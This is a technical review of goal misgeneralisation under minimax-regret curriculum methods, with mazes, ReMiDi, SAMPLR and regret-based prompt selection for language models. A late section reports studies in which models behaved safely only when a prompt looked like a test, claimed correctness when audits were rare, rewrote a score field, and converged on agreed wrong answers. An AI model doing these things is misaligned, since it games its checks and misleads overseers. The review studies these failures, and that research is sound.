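G_Φ(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′ in Φ. It is taken separately for each level, so when the cheese is on the left, the comparison is with a mouse that always goes left. The irreducible regret of a distribution Λ is the lowest average regret that any one policy in Φ can achieve on it:

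G_min(Λ) = min G_Φ(π; Λ)

If the cheese is behind each door equally often, the irreducible regret is 0.5. If it is behind the left door nine times in ten, a mouse that always goes left has an average regret of 0.1, which is the lowest possible.

### Theorem 3

Let M be the smallest worst-case regret that any policy in Φ can achieve. With two doors, M is 0.5. The irreducible regret gap is the difference between M and the irreducible regret in deployment:

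g = M − G_min(Λ_deploy)

The gap is never negative. Theorem 3 states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of M, then

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε − g

where the maximum is again over Φ. The guarantee has weakened from ε to ε + g. The proof has three steps.

1. On any distribution, a policy's average regret is a fixed number, the average of the best returns in each level, minus its own average return. The policy with the lowest average regret is therefore the one with the highest average return. It follows that the amount by which a policy's regret exceeds G_min(Λ) equals the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible average.
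2. The adversary could have picked the deployment distribution, so the policy's average regret there is at most M + ε.
3. Subtracting G_min(Λ_deploy) leaves a shortfall in return of at most M + ε − G_min(Λ_deploy), which is ε + g.

When the agent can see the whole level, M and G_min are both 0, and the result reduces to Theorem 2. Otherwise, the guarantee depends on the levels the agent faces in deployment. The table assumes two doors and an ε of 0.02. "Visible mazes" are mazes that the mouse can see in full.

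| Levels in deployment | Irreducible regret | Gap | Guaranteed to be within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, with cheese equally often on each side | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 of the best |
| Doors, with cheese on the left nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.42 of the best |
| Half visible mazes, half evenly split doors | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 of the best |
| Visible mazes only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.52 of the best |

The last row is the worrying one for goal misgeneralisation. A mouse could choose between the doors by tossing a coin and, in every visible maze with the cheese away from the corner, go to the cheese half the time and to the corner the other half. Its regret never exceeds M = 0.5, so it satisfies the minimax regret objective with ε = 0. Yet it loses about half the available return in those visible mazes, even though nothing in them is hidden.

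More doors make this worse. With ten, a guess succeeds one time in ten, so M is 0.9, and the mouse can chase the corner nine times in ten and still count as optimal. Penalties also raise M. If there are two doors and the wrong one gives a reward of −1 instead of 0, a coin toss averages 0 while the right door gives 1, so M is 1. A mouse that never goes to the cheese in a visible maze then still counts as optimal.

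### Why training stalls

The same problem can stop an agent from learning. Once the mouse chooses between the two doors with equal probability, the door levels have a regret of 0.5, which further training cannot reduce. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing these levels as long as the mouse's regret in visible mazes is lower. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Beukman and colleagues give an example using T-mazes, where the goal is at the end of one of two arms and the agent can't see which. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and going the wrong way gives -1. In ordinary mazes, reaching the goal gives at most 0.9 and failing gives 0. Even the best policy has a regret of 1 on the T-mazes, so an ideal adversary ends up showing each T-maze half the time and never showing ordinary mazes. They note that an agent that fails every ordinary maze has a regret of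 up to 0.9 there, which it could reduce to 0 by training on them.

The objective does not favour the agent that solves ordinary mazes over the one that fails them, so chance and the network's starting weights usually decide which one training produces. Inductive biases, which did not affect the guarantee in Theorem 2, therefore matter again, and a network inclined to head for the corner could keep doing so.

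Other ways of scoring levels don't clearly solve this. Monette and colleagues cite regret stagnation as one reason to look beyond regret, and discuss learnability as an alternative. But a mouse that tosses a coin between two doors succeeds half the time, which gives the door levels the highest possible learnability. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) proposes choosing levels partly for their novelty, which would at least bring neglected mazes back into training. Forcing the adversary to spread its choices more widely would also help, though much of the training would still be on levels from which the agent can learn nothing more.

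### Refining the objective

Beukman and colleagues' own remedy is to keep solving the game after the worst levels are settled. They call the objective Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. The ideal procedure is as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game. This gives a policy and a set of levels that the adversary chooses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every history of observations and actions that could arise in those levels.
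3. Remove those levels from the adversary's options. Solve the game again on the remaining levels, letting the agent change its behaviour only where step 2 has not fixed it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until some adversary has chosen every level.

The first round fixes the mouse's policy of choosing between the doors with equal probability. In the second round, the adversary can choose only visible mazes, where the mouse can achieve zero regret, so going to the corner half the time no longer minimises the mouse's maximum regret.

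The guarantee is that the policy remains optimal by minimax regret, its regret in levels from earlier rounds stays the same, and its largest regret over the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next. This largest regret can't rise because the agent can always keep its previous policy.

The refinement could not improve the mouse's first moves in a visible maze that began with the same view as a door level, because those moves would already be fixed. Beukman and colleagues show that demanding minimax regret afresh at every point in an episode can backfire. Suppose an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after getting a clue that is right 99% of the time. Trusting the clue gives an expected regret of $2 in either level, since one time in a hundred the agent ends up $200 worse off than it could have been. If the agent applies minimax regret only after seeing the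 clue, it ignores how reliable the clue is and bets at random, with an expected regret of $100.

### Experiments with ReMiDi

Beukman and colleagues approximate the refined objective with ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), an algorithm based on robust PLR. It fills one buffer with high-regret levels and trains on them for a fixed number of rounds, then starts a new buffer. To decide whether a level belongs in the new buffer, it replays the agent's actions in the levels stored earlier. If the agent would have seen exactly the same things in one of them, it rejects the new level. If the views differ at some point, it may store the level, but it updates the policy only on the part of the episode that looks different.

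The researchers compared ReMiDi with ordinary robust PLR, using exact regret for both where they could calculate it. In the first maze experiment, half of all randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these and did badly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to other levels after the first buffer and solved more of the test mazes. In another experiment, the adversary could blank out the agent's view. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on levels where the view was blank and again did worse than ReMiDi, though it still solved many test mazes.

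A game with 64 levers gave the clearest result. One lever was correct, and the agent could sometimes see which. When it could, the reward was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When it couldn't, the rewards were 10 and −10. Guessing at random when the answer is hidden gives a regret of about 19.7, while always pulling a wrong lever when the answer is visible gives a regret of 2. When the answer was hidden, agents trained with ReMiDi and robust PLR both found the correct lever about one time in 64, which is the best possible. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agents always chose correctly, while robust PLR's agents effectively chose at random.

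The researchers also trained simulated robots to walk. In some levels, the robot instead had to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the return for walking after training, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Adversary that minimises return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
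| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These are large differences, but Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They acknowledge that such regret has caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that an agent with a limited view can often still do well everywhere. With the mouse's discount factor, for example, spending 50 extra steps searching for the cheese lowers the return by only about 0.05. Another reason is that errors in estimating regret partly hide the problem, so the better estimates that would have helped in keys and chests could make training stall more often in environments with hidden information.

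ReMiDi must also check whether earlier levels could have produced what the agent has just seen. This is easy in a small deterministic simulator but much harder in other environments, where the algorithm might have to learn a model of what each buffer can produce. ReMiDi's guarantee holds only if every round reaches an equilibrium, and the full procedure could take as many rounds as there are levels. In practice, the researchers used two or four rounds.

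### An untested combination

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether the refined objective reduces goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of this kind could close the gap in Theorem 3, but they didn't run ReMiDi, and the mouse sees everything in all three of their tasks. Beukman and colleagues measured whether agents could still solve neglected levels, but none of their tasks included a proxy goal.

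The two problems are similar enough that success seems plausible. A direct test would add door levels to the cheese-in-the-corner task, with a penalty for choosing the wrong door. Robust PLR with exact regret should then fill its buffer with door levels, and the mouse should keep going to the corner. ReMiDi should move beyond the door levels and find the mazes that distinguish the cheese from the corner. Like robust PLR, it would still depend on random draws to supply those mazes.

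### When the chosen levels distort beliefs

Even after the refinement, the mouse still picks a door by coin toss. Beukman and colleagues prove that, at every point it can reach, a refined policy acts as well as possible given some belief about which level it is in. That belief need not match how often each level occurs in deployment. A coin toss makes sense if the cheese is equally likely to be behind either door. If the cheese is behind the left door nine times in ten, the mouse earns 0.5 on average, when it could have earned 0.9 by always choosing left.

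An adversary that picks levels with high regret also changes how often each fact the agent can't see occurs in training. For example, a self-driving car that trains mostly on icy roads may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather, because it expects ice that it can't see. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem and calls it curriculum-induced covariate shift.

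In one experiment, an agent had to get through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit was correct in each level, and the agent couldn't tell which. The apple was correct 70% of the time and worth 3, while the banana was worth 10, so always choosing the banana earns more on average (3) than always choosing the apple (2.1). Robust PLR's adversary kept changing which fruit was usually correct, so its agents did worse than those trained with domain randomisation. When the researchers let the adversary choose the rooms but kept the apple correct 70% of the time, the agents learned to get through more rooms and did better than with either method.

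That fix gives up control of the hidden facts, which is a drawback if the agent needs extra practice with rare ones such as ice. The researchers' fuller solution, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), keeps that control but corrects what the agent learns from each step:

1. The adversary picks a level, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. At each step, the algorithm works out how likely each hidden fact would be in deployment, given what the agent has seen so far, and draws a set of facts at those rates.
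3. A second simulator carries out the agent's action under the drawn facts.
4. The agent learns from the reward and next situation in the second simulator.

The agent thus trains in the difficult situations that the adversary picks, but learns from outcomes that occur at realistic rates. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a racing game with invisible ice. In deployment, ice covered about 6% of the track on average. The table gives the average return on unfamiliar tracks.

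| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in deployment | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% of the track | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of the track | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR made the agents more robust to heavy ice without making them too cautious in ordinary conditions. Robust PLR had the opposite problem to the timid car in the example. Its agents encountered less ice than under domain randomisation, probably because clear tracks offer higher returns and so allow more regret.

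SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any situation, and a known or estimated probability for each hidden fact in deployment. Minimax regret is attractive largely because it doesn't need such probabilities. SAMPLR also assumes that the adversary's levels cover everything that can happen in deployment. Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the adversary puts all its probability on levels with irreducible regret, so SAMPLR doesn't replace their refinement.

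Hidden information also makes a wrong goal harder to recognise. Suppose the mouse sees only the squares around it, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Even a mouse that wants only cheese should then check the corner first, so its first moves would look just like those of a mouse that wants to reach the corner. If the corner is empty, the cheese-seeking mouse keeps searching, while the other stays there. An adversary that kept the cheese out of the corner during training might teach the cheese-seeking mouse to search there last. If the cheese were usually in the corner in deployment, the mouse would waste time because of a wrong belief, even though its goal was right.

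## When revealing situations or correct rewards are missing

Theorem 2 covers only the mazes that training can use, and it measures success by whatever reward training uses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that training can include distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them, and that the reward in those levels favours the intended goal.

### When no available level separates the goals

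Suppose every maze available before deployment has its cheese in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to that corner earns the best possible return in all of them, so its regret is zero in each maze and it satisfies the minimax regret objective exactly.

Changing the training objective wouldn't help, because an agent that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner can behave identically in these mazes. Only the network's inductive biases or another source of information could favour the cheese-seeking agent.

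Adding a single maze with the cheese elsewhere is only a partial remedy. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in that maze. But a mouse that treats that maze as an exception, and goes to the corner in all others, has no regret in any available maze. The designer has to rely on the network to learn the general rule rather than the exception.

A designer with a simulator can often add many more such mazes, since moving the cheese may take one line of code. ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even at α = 0 when its edits could move the cheese. But an adversary can vary only what the programmer made adjustable. If the program always draws the cheese and its dish as one object, no search for high-regret levels will separate them.

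### Training inside a learned world

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what an environment will do next. An agent can train on these predictions instead of in a hand-built simulator. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) combined this approach with prioritised level replay in seven Procgen games. For each game, they recorded a million steps of play by expert, half-trained and random agents across 200 levels. One network learned to predict the next image, and another to predict rewards and the end of the episode.

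Each imagined episode started from a recorded situation and ran for a limited number of steps. The algorithm stored starting situations and episode lengths, and replayed those where the agent had done better than its critic predicted. The table shows average returns on new levels over three training runs. The middle column gives the best of six methods that learned from the recordings without a world model.

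| Game | World model with replay | Best method without a world model | World model with random starts and lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 6.20 | 5.31 | 5.36 |
| Maze | 5.41 | 4.32 | 4.62 |
| Jumper | 5.78 | 3.92 | 4.11 |

Selecting imagined episodes clearly helped, but the tests don't show which goal the agents learned. In standard CoinRun, the coin is at the far right in new levels too.

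The method also has two weaknesses as a source of distinguishing levels. If every recording shows the coin at the far right, no imagined episode can start with the coin anywhere else. Even if an imagined episode did have the coin halfway along, the predicted reward might be wrong, because "reached the coin" and "reached the end" fit the recorded rewards equally well and the reward predictor can learn the same proxy as the agent.

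Güzel and colleagues hope to use much larger world models trained on internet video. Those videos would probably show coins and cheese in many places, which would reduce the first weakness. The second would remain, because videos don't include the designer's rewards.

### A guarantee for the reward as written

Let R′ be the reward function that training actually uses. The proof of Theorem 2 works for any reward function, so for R′ it guarantees that

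V_R′(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V_R′(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

If R′ is flawed, the theorem guarantees that the agent pursues the flawed reward almost perfectly.

How much this costs depends on where the flaws are. The following bound is a short derivation, not one of the published theorems. Suppose R′ is wrong in a share q of the levels in deployment and correct in the rest. If the agent sees the whole level, its regret by R′ is at most ε in every level. Where R′ is correct, its regret by the intended goal is therefore also at most ε. Elsewhere it could lose everything, which is at most 1 when returns lie between 0 and 1. The average loss is at most

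(1 − q)ε + q

With ε at 0.02 and q at 0.01, the limit is about 0.03. If q is 0.9 instead, the limit is about 0.90, which guarantees very little. The second case is more worrying because designers mostly check rewards in ordinary situations. If the reward is wrong only when the cheese is outside the corner, and most deployment mazes are like this, q is close to 1.

Whether the adversary would make things worse by concentrating training on the flaw depends on the kind of flaw. The table covers mazes with the cheese outside the corner. Reaching the cheese or any target that gives a reward ends the episode, and the best route to each target earns 0.9 times that target's reward. Regret is measured using R′, because the adversary has access to no other reward.

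| What R′ pays in these mazes | Regret of a corner-seeker | Regret of a cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the cheese (correct) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for the corner | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 for the cheese, 5 for touching a faulty wall | 4.5 | 3.6 |

When R′ gives no reward, the adversary has no reason to choose these mazes, so the corner-seeker keeps going to the corner. When R′ rewards reaching the corner, the adversary doesn't choose these mazes for a corner-seeker, but it does choose them for a cheese-seeker until the mouse learns to go to the corner. The adversary chooses mazes with the faulty wall whichever goal the mouse has, and training continues there until the mouse learns to touch the wall.

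Training for average return might never have taught the mouse to touch the faulty wall. If the wall appears in one maze in a thousand, touching it raises a cheese-seeker's average return by only 0.0036. Minimax regret training can find rare mistakes in the reward for the same reason that it is good at finding rare mistakes by the agent.

Estimating regret complicates this a little. Max-latest uses the highest return so far, so it would not reflect the faulty wall until the mouse touched it by accident. The highest return would then exceed 1, which should be impossible in a maze with one piece of cheese. A designer who regularly checked the buffer could notice this and repair the reward.

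### Flawed rewards in language model training

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied an adversary and an unreliable reward together. One language model acted as both a proposer, which wrote a short Python program and an input, and a solver, which predicted what the program would print. The proposer received more reward when the solver failed more often. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same output both times they were run.

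With the filter, the model's accuracy on separate test problems rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the solver was rewarded for matching the program's real output. This happened because the proposer filled training with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering.

Another version of the reward ignored the real output. The solver gave 16 answers to each problem, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that matched it. Without the filter, the solver learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned nearly the maximum reward. It earned more on ambiguous programs than on clear ones, because agreement was easiest on ambiguous programs. Letting through 5% of the programs that failed the check widened the gap between reward and accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44.

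The proposer maximised failure instead of regret, so it resembles an adversary that looks for low returns. An adversary with exact regret would gain little from a program with random output, since no solver can predict that output. The experiment shows that selecting for difficulty can fill training with tasks where the reward is useless, and that checking the tasks can prevent this without changing the reward. The mouse's designer could similarly train only on mazes where someone has verified the reward, but this filter could also remove rare distinguishing mazes.

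Flawed rewards cause trouble without an adversary as well. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, a team from IBM and the University of Notre Dame presented four "vulnerability games", described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. Each contained a deliberate loophole:

- Models answered harmful and harmless requests written in different styles. They learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely otherwise.
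- Models graded their own answers, with occasional audits. When audits were infrequent, they always claimed to be correct.
- Models wrote summaries for a reward based on overlapping words. They scored well with less useful summaries.
- Models submitted code in a file that also contained a score field. They changed the score instead of solving the task.

Models found these loopholes during ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to cheat. They discovered some by chance and then repeated them because they earned reward. IBM Research also reports that models that had learned one exploit found others faster, and that a model trained on a cheating model's outputs cheated more.

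IBM Research says this problem can arise even with a correct reward function. In the last three games, however, the training signal rewarded something the designers didn't want, so they are better evidence about wrong rewards than about wrong goals. They suggest that the second assumption is fragile, although planted loopholes can't show how common natural ones are. The self-grading game also suggests using an adversary to choose which answers to audit, since it would have a reason to pick the ones where the model makes false claims.

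### Treating the goal as uncertain

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as underspecified in rare, distinguishing levels. An older proposal, inverse reward design, offers a starting point. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed treating the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, gathered in the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer who wants R writes R′ with a probability proportional to

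exp(b · V_R(π_R′; Λ_train))

where π_R′ is the policy that optimises R′, V_R is its return by R, and b measures how reliably the designer chooses. If every training maze has its cheese in the corner, "cheese" and "corner" give every policy the same return. The written reward then says nothing about which of the two the designer wants, and the agent should remain as uncertain as it was before.

An agent in that position could minimise its largest regret over candidate goals as well as levels:

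min_π max_θ,ᵢ G_Rᵢ(π; θ)

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the goals that still fit the evidence. Suppose the cheese is ten steps away and the corner twelve. A mouse that goes only to the cheese has a regret of 0.989 if the designer wanted the corner. One that visits the corner first, and reaches the cheese on step 30, has a regret of 0 by the corner and 0.020 by the cheese. It wastes a little time but does well either way.

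This fails when achieving one goal rules out another. In "cheese on a dish", the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object. When both are equally far away, the best it can do is choose at random, which gives a regret of about 0.5 under each goal, as with the two closed doors. The candidate goals must also include the intended one, which is hard to ensure when nobody has noticed the ambiguity.

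Marklund and colleagues distinguish two reasons a designer may be uncertain. One is ignorance of facts, such as how the environment works. The other, which they call specification uncertainty, arises when the designer could in principle write something down but hasn't had the time. They treat uncertainty about the reward as entirely of this second kind, so more effort by the designer could reduce it. They also note that the current state of the world contains information about what people want, because people have arranged much of it to suit themselves. An agent could take this as a reason to leave an unbroken vase alone.

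### Asking an expert

If no policy can satisfy every candidate goal, the agent needs more information, which it could get by asking for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far right, and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose its next action whenever it asked for help.

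Deciding when to ask for help is difficult. Five of the tested rules relied on the agent's uncertainty about its next move. One had the agent ask whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. With each of the five, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it rarely asked. But it usually asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that has firmly learned to run right has little reason to be uncertain until it reaches the wall and nothing happens.

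Two other rules used an anomaly detector, a network trained to flag inputs unlike those seen before. The detector worked better on signals from inside the agent than on the raw image. But asking the expert at random did about as well as the anomaly detector and clearly better than the five uncertainty rules, probably because the expert was brought in earlier.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules directly on the test levels, with the expert available. Both did far better than the others. The first used the screen as input, and called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The second used only the signals in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the expert could guide the agent's jump.

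Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no rule based on that state could detect that the coin is in the wrong place. But their evidence comes from near the end of the network. Mini and colleagues found signals that tracked the cheese halfway through their maze network, so the CoinRun agent might also detect the coin early and discard the information later.

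A larger follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), also had mixed results. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including simulated robot tasks, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. The agent could also take control back from the expert. No method was consistently best, and all of them performed much worse than a policy trained on the test conditions.

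The agents in that study had no access to the expert during training, so the researchers chose a policy for when to ask for help by simulating the situation on the training tasks. A weaker agent, trained on only a few of the tasks, stood in for the novice, and the fully trained agent stood in for the expert. This worked well for choosing a policy. But the weaker agent fails because it lacks skill, so the simulation may not show when a skilful agent with the wrong goal should ask for help.

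An agent that can ask for help doesn't need training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal, but it does need someone who knows the right action during deployment and can supply it in time.

### Feedback from a language model

The expert could instead give its opinion during training. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo for this in the Procgen maze. The cheese was always in a region at the top right, and they varied the size of the region from run to run. Their method had five steps:

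1. Train the mouse for two-thirds of the planned 75 million steps, then record 300 of its runs.
2. Describe the task to GPT-4, show it the runs and ask how the mouse's goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.
3. Follow its suggestion to vary the location, and record 158 runs with the cheese in random places, without training the mouse on them.
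4. Ask GPT-4 which run it prefers in each of 1,800 pairs, and train a reward model to predict its preferences. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever run came second, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders.
5. Finish training the mouse in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the original reward.

The mouse kept its full score in the original mazes. With the cheese in random places, it did better than an ordinarily trained mouse for seven region sizes and about the same for three. The improvement was greatest at size 4. There was no improvement at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same corner.

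That last result is unsurprising. The reward model may have learned to penalise ignoring the cheese, but the mouse then trained only in mazes where going to the corner never meant ignoring the cheese, so it had no chance to make that mistake and be corrected. The method also needed distinguishing mazes for the third step, so it relaxes the first assumption less than it may seem.

The second step may be the most useful. GPT-4 identified the ambiguity even though it couldn't solve the mazes itself. Given this warning, a designer who could train in new mazes could add some with the cheese elsewhere. However, the researchers already knew the answer and had asked about exactly this kind of failure, so a harder test would use a proxy that nobody had noticed.

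The agent can also be given a description of its task in ordinary language, as in 2023 work by Starace that Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite, to influence its inductive biases. If the mouse reads "get the cheese" in every maze, but learns the word "cheese" only from those mazes, it could still take the word to mean the corner. The description should help more if the network has already learned from other text and images that cheese can be anywhere. Such a description makes the right goal more likely but doesn't replace the guarantee.

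### Policies that people can read

A designer might also inspect the policy before using it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree, rather than a neural network, as the policy. A decision tree is a series of if-then tests, such as "if the square ahead is lava, turn left", so a person can follow the whole policy. Other methods often train a network first and then approximate it with a tree, which may behave differently from the network.

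The paper's case study uses DistShift, a small gridworld with a goal and patches of lava in fixed places. The researchers could tell from the tree that the agent would fail if the goal and lava moved, and tests confirmed that it got stuck. They then retrained it with the goal and lava in random places.

The study calls this goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck looks more like one that has lost its skills. Reading the tree revealed the problem without any distinguishing levels, an advantage over behavioural tests, but fixing it still required training in such levels. The approach may also be hard to extend. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a thesis that covers SYMPOL, Marton (2026) notes that tree-based models have serious limitations with images and text.

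### Prompts as levels

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, typically using scores from a reward model, which is a separate network that predicts which responses people prefer. The ideas behind minimax regret apply fairly directly to this setting.

| In the maze | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Level | A prompt, or a task with its files, tools and tests |
| Return | The score of a response |
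| Best possible return | The highest score that any response could get |
| Max-latest regret estimate | The best sampled score minus the average sampled score |

For an agent that follows instructions, the level should include the instruction as well as the surroundings. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) did this in gridworlds, with tasks such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most random combinations of task and gridworld were impossible. Agents trained by domain randomisation solved almost nothing, but agents trained with robust PLR or ACCEL, which chose tasks and gridworlds together by estimated regret, did much better.

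*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) used regret to choose training prompts for a language model. Its method, eva, samples several responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It estimates regret as the gap between the best score and either the average or the worst one. It then picks prompts with probability proportional to this gap, rewrites them into new variants, much as ACCEL edits mazes, and trains the model on the results.

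The researchers tested eva on the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B, using Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. After one round of ordinary preference training, the model's win rate was 51.6%. A further round with eva raised it to 60.1%, compared with 59.8% for a further round on new human-written prompts. When the researchers chose the prompts to rewrite uniformly at random instead of by regret, the win rate was 57.5%. Choosing by regret therefore accounted for about 2.6 points of the 8.5-point gain, while rewriting and further training accounted for most of the rest.

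The regret estimate has known weaknesses. Suppose a model has learned to agree with the user when it should give correct answers, and a user states a false belief. The reward is 0.9 for correcting the user and 0.2 for agreeing. The table shows the regret estimate from eight sampled responses. In the last row, the reward model's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Sampled responses | Best score | Average score | Estimated regret | True regret |
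|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight agree with the user | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| One corrects the user, seven agree | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| All eight correct the user, with noisy scores | about 1.04 | about 0.9 | about 0.14 | 0 |

The first row corresponds to a mouse that never finds the cheese. The last row shows how noise alone can make a prompt look useful, which would draw training towards prompts where the reward model is least reliable. Ye and colleagues assume the reward model is correct and keep it fixed. They acknowledge that their rewritten prompts may differ from those the reward model was trained on, in which case it would need further training too. In their experiments, better reward models produced larger gains.

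Programming and mathematics avoid part of this problem. If a task has a known solution and an automatic check, the best possible return is 1 and regret is the model's failure rate. Exact regret is therefore much easier to compute than in the maze, which needed a special solver. But the check has to be sound, because measured regret would have been zero for the model that changed its own score in the IBM experiment.

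Theorem 2 also applies less directly to language models. Two people may type the same prompt and want different things, so some regret is unavoidable, as in levels with hidden information. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so the goal isn't to get the highest possible score on every prompt.

None of these studies of regret-based selection measures goal misgeneralisation. Ye and colleagues report win rates, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report how many tasks the agents solved. The closest evidence about wrong goals is IBM's experiment with writing styles, which had no regret-based adversary.

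A direct test could use questions in which the user suggests an answer. The suggestion would be wrong in a small share α of training prompts and right in the rest, and the reward would always favour the correct answer. Researchers could compare selecting training prompts at random with selecting them by regret, then score the trained models on prompts with wrong suggestions, both for correctness and for agreement with the user. Asking the same questions without a suggestion would show whether a model that agreed with the user could otherwise answer correctly. Researchers would also need to test the models before training, because a language model, unlike the mouse, may already tend to agree.
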